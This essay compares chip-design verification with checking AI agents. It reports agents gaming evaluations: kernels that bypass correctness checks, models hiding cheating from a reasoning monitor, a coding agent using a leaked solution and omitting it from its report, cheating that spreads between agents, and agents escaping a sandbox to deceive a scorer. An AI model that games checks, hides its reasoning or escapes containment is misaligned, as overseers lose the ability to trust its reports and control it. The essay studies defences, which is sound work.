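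Older tools also exploited gaps, but mostly in the rules and constraints people gave them. A C compiler may delete a programmer's overflow check because the C standard allows it. If AMD's engineers had given a synthesis tool their mistaken constraint that a register always holds 0000, the tool could have produced gates that were wrong for every value the register actually holds. People can at least read the standard or the constraint and correct it.

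A program can also find gaps in its checker without understanding the checker, by generating many candidates and keeping the ones that score well.

### Kernels that passed without doing the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to turn PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels (code that runs on Nvidia's graphics processors). The system then used an evolutionary search to make the kernels faster, and Sakana claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the speedups. According to an update in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that "in a number of cases" let it bypass the correctness check.

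The task was the safest kind, since every kernel had a PyTorch version to match. The reference was fine, but the comparison code was flawed.

Choosing the fastest candidate makes such a flaw much more damaging. Suppose a system writes 1,000 kernels, of which 999 have real speedups of at most threefold and one skips the work but appears to be 100 times as fast. A small random sample would almost certainly miss the fake kernel, but ranking by speed puts it first.

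Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows that the problem was not limited to Sakana's own code. Some kernels also passed the checks in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana built a stricter benchmark in response, and KernelBench's makers tightened their tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that passed by calling an existing library to do the work, and others that did nothing. It also offers a guideline for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible, which is useful because a processor can do only so much arithmetic per second.

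A year later, other researchers still had to clean up Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels before they could compare their own work with it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) starts with the fastest kernel marked correct, reviews it for gaming, and moves on to the next fastest if that one fails.

Weak checks are also common outside GPU programming. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that use the command line, and found that frontier models could cheat on 323 of them (16 percent) when given only the task description.

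### Misalignment as a kind of bug

Yoav Hollander, who helped invent coverage-driven verification and later worked on testing self-driving cars, thinks chip verification has a lot to offer AI alignment. In 2026 he began a series of posts called "Alignment as a verification problem". He calls an AI system aligned if it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, within the limits they set, in all the situations where they use it. *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Hollander, 2026) argues that many alignment failures are like ordinary specification bugs: "The system did what we requested, and what we requested missed the point."

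Hollander's real-life example is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a crossing. Nobody had written down that a robot doing nothing can be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it. He says such bugs are obvious once found but impossible to list in advance. In his experience, they ruin more projects and kill more people than implementation mistakes do.

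Other failures come from training data that fits two rules. Hollander imagines a medical AI that should take special care with severe cases. In its training data, a doctor was usually present when the case was severe, so the model could equally well have learned to take special care whenever a doctor is present.

| Case | In the training data | Rule A: take care if severe | Rule B: take care if a doctor is present |
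|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, doctor present | Common | Careful | Careful |
| Mild, no doctor | Common | Quick | Quick |
| Severe, no doctor | Rare | Careful | **Quick** |
| Mild, doctor present | Rare | Quick | Careful |

The model may appear to behave well only under supervision, even though it isn't exploiting the check. Coverage-driven verification is good at finding this kind of failure. If engineers list severity and supervision as separate dimensions and test every combination, the combination in the third row exposes the problem.

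Testers can even catch some deliberate hiding. A model that cuts corners only where it predicts no one will look may reveal this in unusual situations it had no reason to prepare for. Testing won't expose the hiding if the model detects every test and behaves well in all of them.

A team that keeps testing will eventually find fewer and fewer new bugs. For a self-driving car, Hollander says this ordinarily means either that the remaining risk is now acceptable or that the testing is stuck and keeps missing the same things. With a very capable AI model, he adds, the system may also be adapting to the tests. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the number of bugs found per week looks the same under each. Bugs can also get harder to find when the system isn't adapting, because testers remove the easy ones first.

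Hollander advises eliminating ordinary failures first, so that fewer explanations remain. He also suggests running new tests on versions of the model saved earlier in training. He expects strategic deception to develop gradually, and it should be easier to catch before it is fully developed. A gap between supervised and unsupervised behaviour that appears in one saved version and widens in later ones would be a warning sign.

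Hollander is "fairly confident" in his view of how misalignment relates to bugs and in the ability of his field's tools to help with much of it. He is much less confident about strategic deception, though hopeful. A reader objected that the only coverage dimension that matters for a deceptive model is whether it is in a test, which nobody can vary from inside a test. Hollander agreed that testing a finished model's behaviour isn't enough against an adversary that can recognise and adapt to measurement, so people also need monitoring and containment. But he replied that models recognise tests by many separate cues, which testers can vary one at a time. He also admitted that his method of scanning saved versions of a model fails if the deception comes from reasoning on the spot instead of developing gradually during training, or if early versions can already recognise the scan.

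These concessions don't undermine his main argument. Most of the failures documented so far do look like bugs, and testing finds them. The analogy is weaker for fixing them. Fixing a bug in a chip removes it, but training a model not to fail a particular test may instead teach it when it is safe to fail. Hollander is considering an experiment that would repeatedly close off the easy ways to cheat and check whether the remaining cheating becomes better hidden. There is already some evidence that it can. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Once the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

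For such cases, Hollander recommends in *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* going back to the point where development went wrong, trying a different solution there, and testing it under severe pressure before continuing. He reasons by analogy from chips and cars. In his earlier proposal, Hollander (2025) acknowledges that the method still relies on "aligned obedience" and leaves strategic deception unsolved.

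### How often agents cheat

The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its cybersecurity tests set clear rules and an intended route to each solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time.

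The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models, acting as an agent, cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

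Small differences in these figures mean little, since the range of uncertainty for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The scenarios also cover more than fooling a test. In one, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. Still, Google's two models are more than 50 percentage points apart, and Opus 5.5 did much better than the older Opus 5, whose rate was 14.1 percent. A high rate of cheating is therefore not inevitable in capable models. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat, but a model that can find them won't necessarily use them.

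A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may follow the rules in real work too, or it may recognise Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. Hollander describes a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5 that makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. A coding agent found a finished solution in a project's version history, recognised that someone was grading the task, used the solution, and didn't mention it in its report to the user. The safety report also says that Anthropic's automated monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

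### Cheating that spreads

Agents often work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this affects cheating. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

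In most experiments the agents could also open a file containing their teammates' code, usually labelled accepted or rejected. The results below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
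| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. A chip team can reject a bad netlist and forget about it, because no synthesis tool will read it and copy the mistake. But if agents share a record of their work, a rejected cheat still shows them a method that works.

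Vaid also found that a one-sentence label, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Among team agents that saw neither the label nor any earlier work, 4 of 68 cheated. The agents that saw the label in effect had two conflicting specifications, the written rule and the way the system decided what to accept, and many followed the second. Employees, too, sometimes learn what their managers want from what those managers approve.

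In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled the work, one planted cheater was enough to start the spread of cheating. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. It was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In smaller experiments, cheating carried over to a new problem within one conversation, but largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

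Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. The effect also varied by model. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one.

### Which safeguards carry over from chip design

Chip teams have long given design and verification to different people, partly so that one misunderstanding doesn't end up in both, and partly because designers who write their own tests can pass by writing easy ones. Hollander describes verification teams, often larger than the design team, whose job is to find as many important bugs per day as they can. He thinks this makes them less prone to "V&V theatre", or verification for show.

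With AI agents, one of the two reasons can hold without the other. A second instance of the same model may share the first one's misreadings but still be good at spotting cheats. Vaid's reviewer was good at this, although it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. Agents can also attack a check before anyone relies on it. Zhong and colleagues propose a "hacker–fixer loop", which alternates between finding ways past a test and repairing the test.

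The system being checked must also be unable to change the specification. A synthesis tool can't rewrite the RTL it started from, but a coding agent can often edit the tests in its own project. The remedy is to keep the requirements, tests, permitted inputs and error tolerances where the agent can't change them, and to run the check on another machine. This takes little work and should carry over well, as long as the agent can't get past the barrier. A barrier of this kind failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. For agents like these, the trusted base has to include the sandbox and the network, which chip designers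 could leave out because their tools didn't try to escape.

Before a design goes to the factory, chip companies run final sign-off checks, preferably with tools that weren't used to produce it, because a design tool and its checker could share a bug. With an agent, it matters more that the agent hasn't been able to practise on the final check. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures cheating by withholding some tasks from the agents.

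Hidden tests lose their value if the agent can try them too often. Suppose an agent has a correct 4-bit adder and may submit as many versions as it likes to a fixed set of hidden tests. It could make the adder give a wrong answer for one input pair at a time and see whether it still passes. After at most 256 submissions, the agent would know every pair in the set. Constrained random testing already prevents this by using new random tests each time.

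### Why a proof is harder to cheat than a test

Even fresh random tests can miss a flaw that someone planted deliberately. An adder that is wrong for just one of its 256 input pairs has about a two-in-three chance of passing 100 random tests. On a 32-bit adder, random testing would practically never find a single bad pair. Accidental bugs are rarely that narrow, although the Pentium's came close. But someone hiding a back door can make it that narrow on purpose.

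An equivalence proof covers every input, so an agent can't hide anything in untested ones. The proof's validity also doesn't depend on how the code was written. Passing tests is evidence only if the author didn't fit the code to them, whereas a valid proof is just as good when it comes from an agent that has read the checker's source code and is willing to cheat.

| What the author does | Tests the author has seen | New random tests | Proof of a fixed statement |
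|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an ordinary mistake | Often caught | Often caught | Caught |
| Fits the code to the known tests | Missed | Usually caught | Caught |
| Hides one bad case among billions | Missed | Almost always missed | Caught |
| Exploits a gap in the specification | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The results in the third column hold only under some conditions, one of which is that the proof checker is correct. Honest compiler developers would rarely run into a bug like those in Alive2's solver, but an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted might find one by trial and error. This risk is the best argument for small checkers, such as the core of Lean or the program that checks a SAT solver's proofs, because people can examine a few thousand lines far more thoroughly than a whole solver.

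Someone other than the agent must also choose the statement to be proved and its assumptions. Otherwise the agent can add a false constraint that lets an incorrect circuit pass. And the proof has to cover the property that matters. For example, a proof that a GPU kernel computes the right numbers wouldn't have exposed the faked timings.

No proof or test helps with the problem in the last row of the table, and agents that exploit checks make it more serious. The postcondition that accepted an empty list did little harm while ordinary programmers wrote the code, because a programmer asked to remove duplicates wouldn't throw the whole list away. An agent searching for the easiest program to prove has a strong reason to write one that returns an empty list. A gap in a specification can therefore be harmless for years and start to matter when an agent takes over the work.

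Vaid's faulty tests were wrong specifications too. A proof tool enforcing them would have accepted only incorrect programs. In all 84 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of satisfying it. It could do this because its instructions gave it a way to stop and explain, an option that circuits in an equivalence check don't have.
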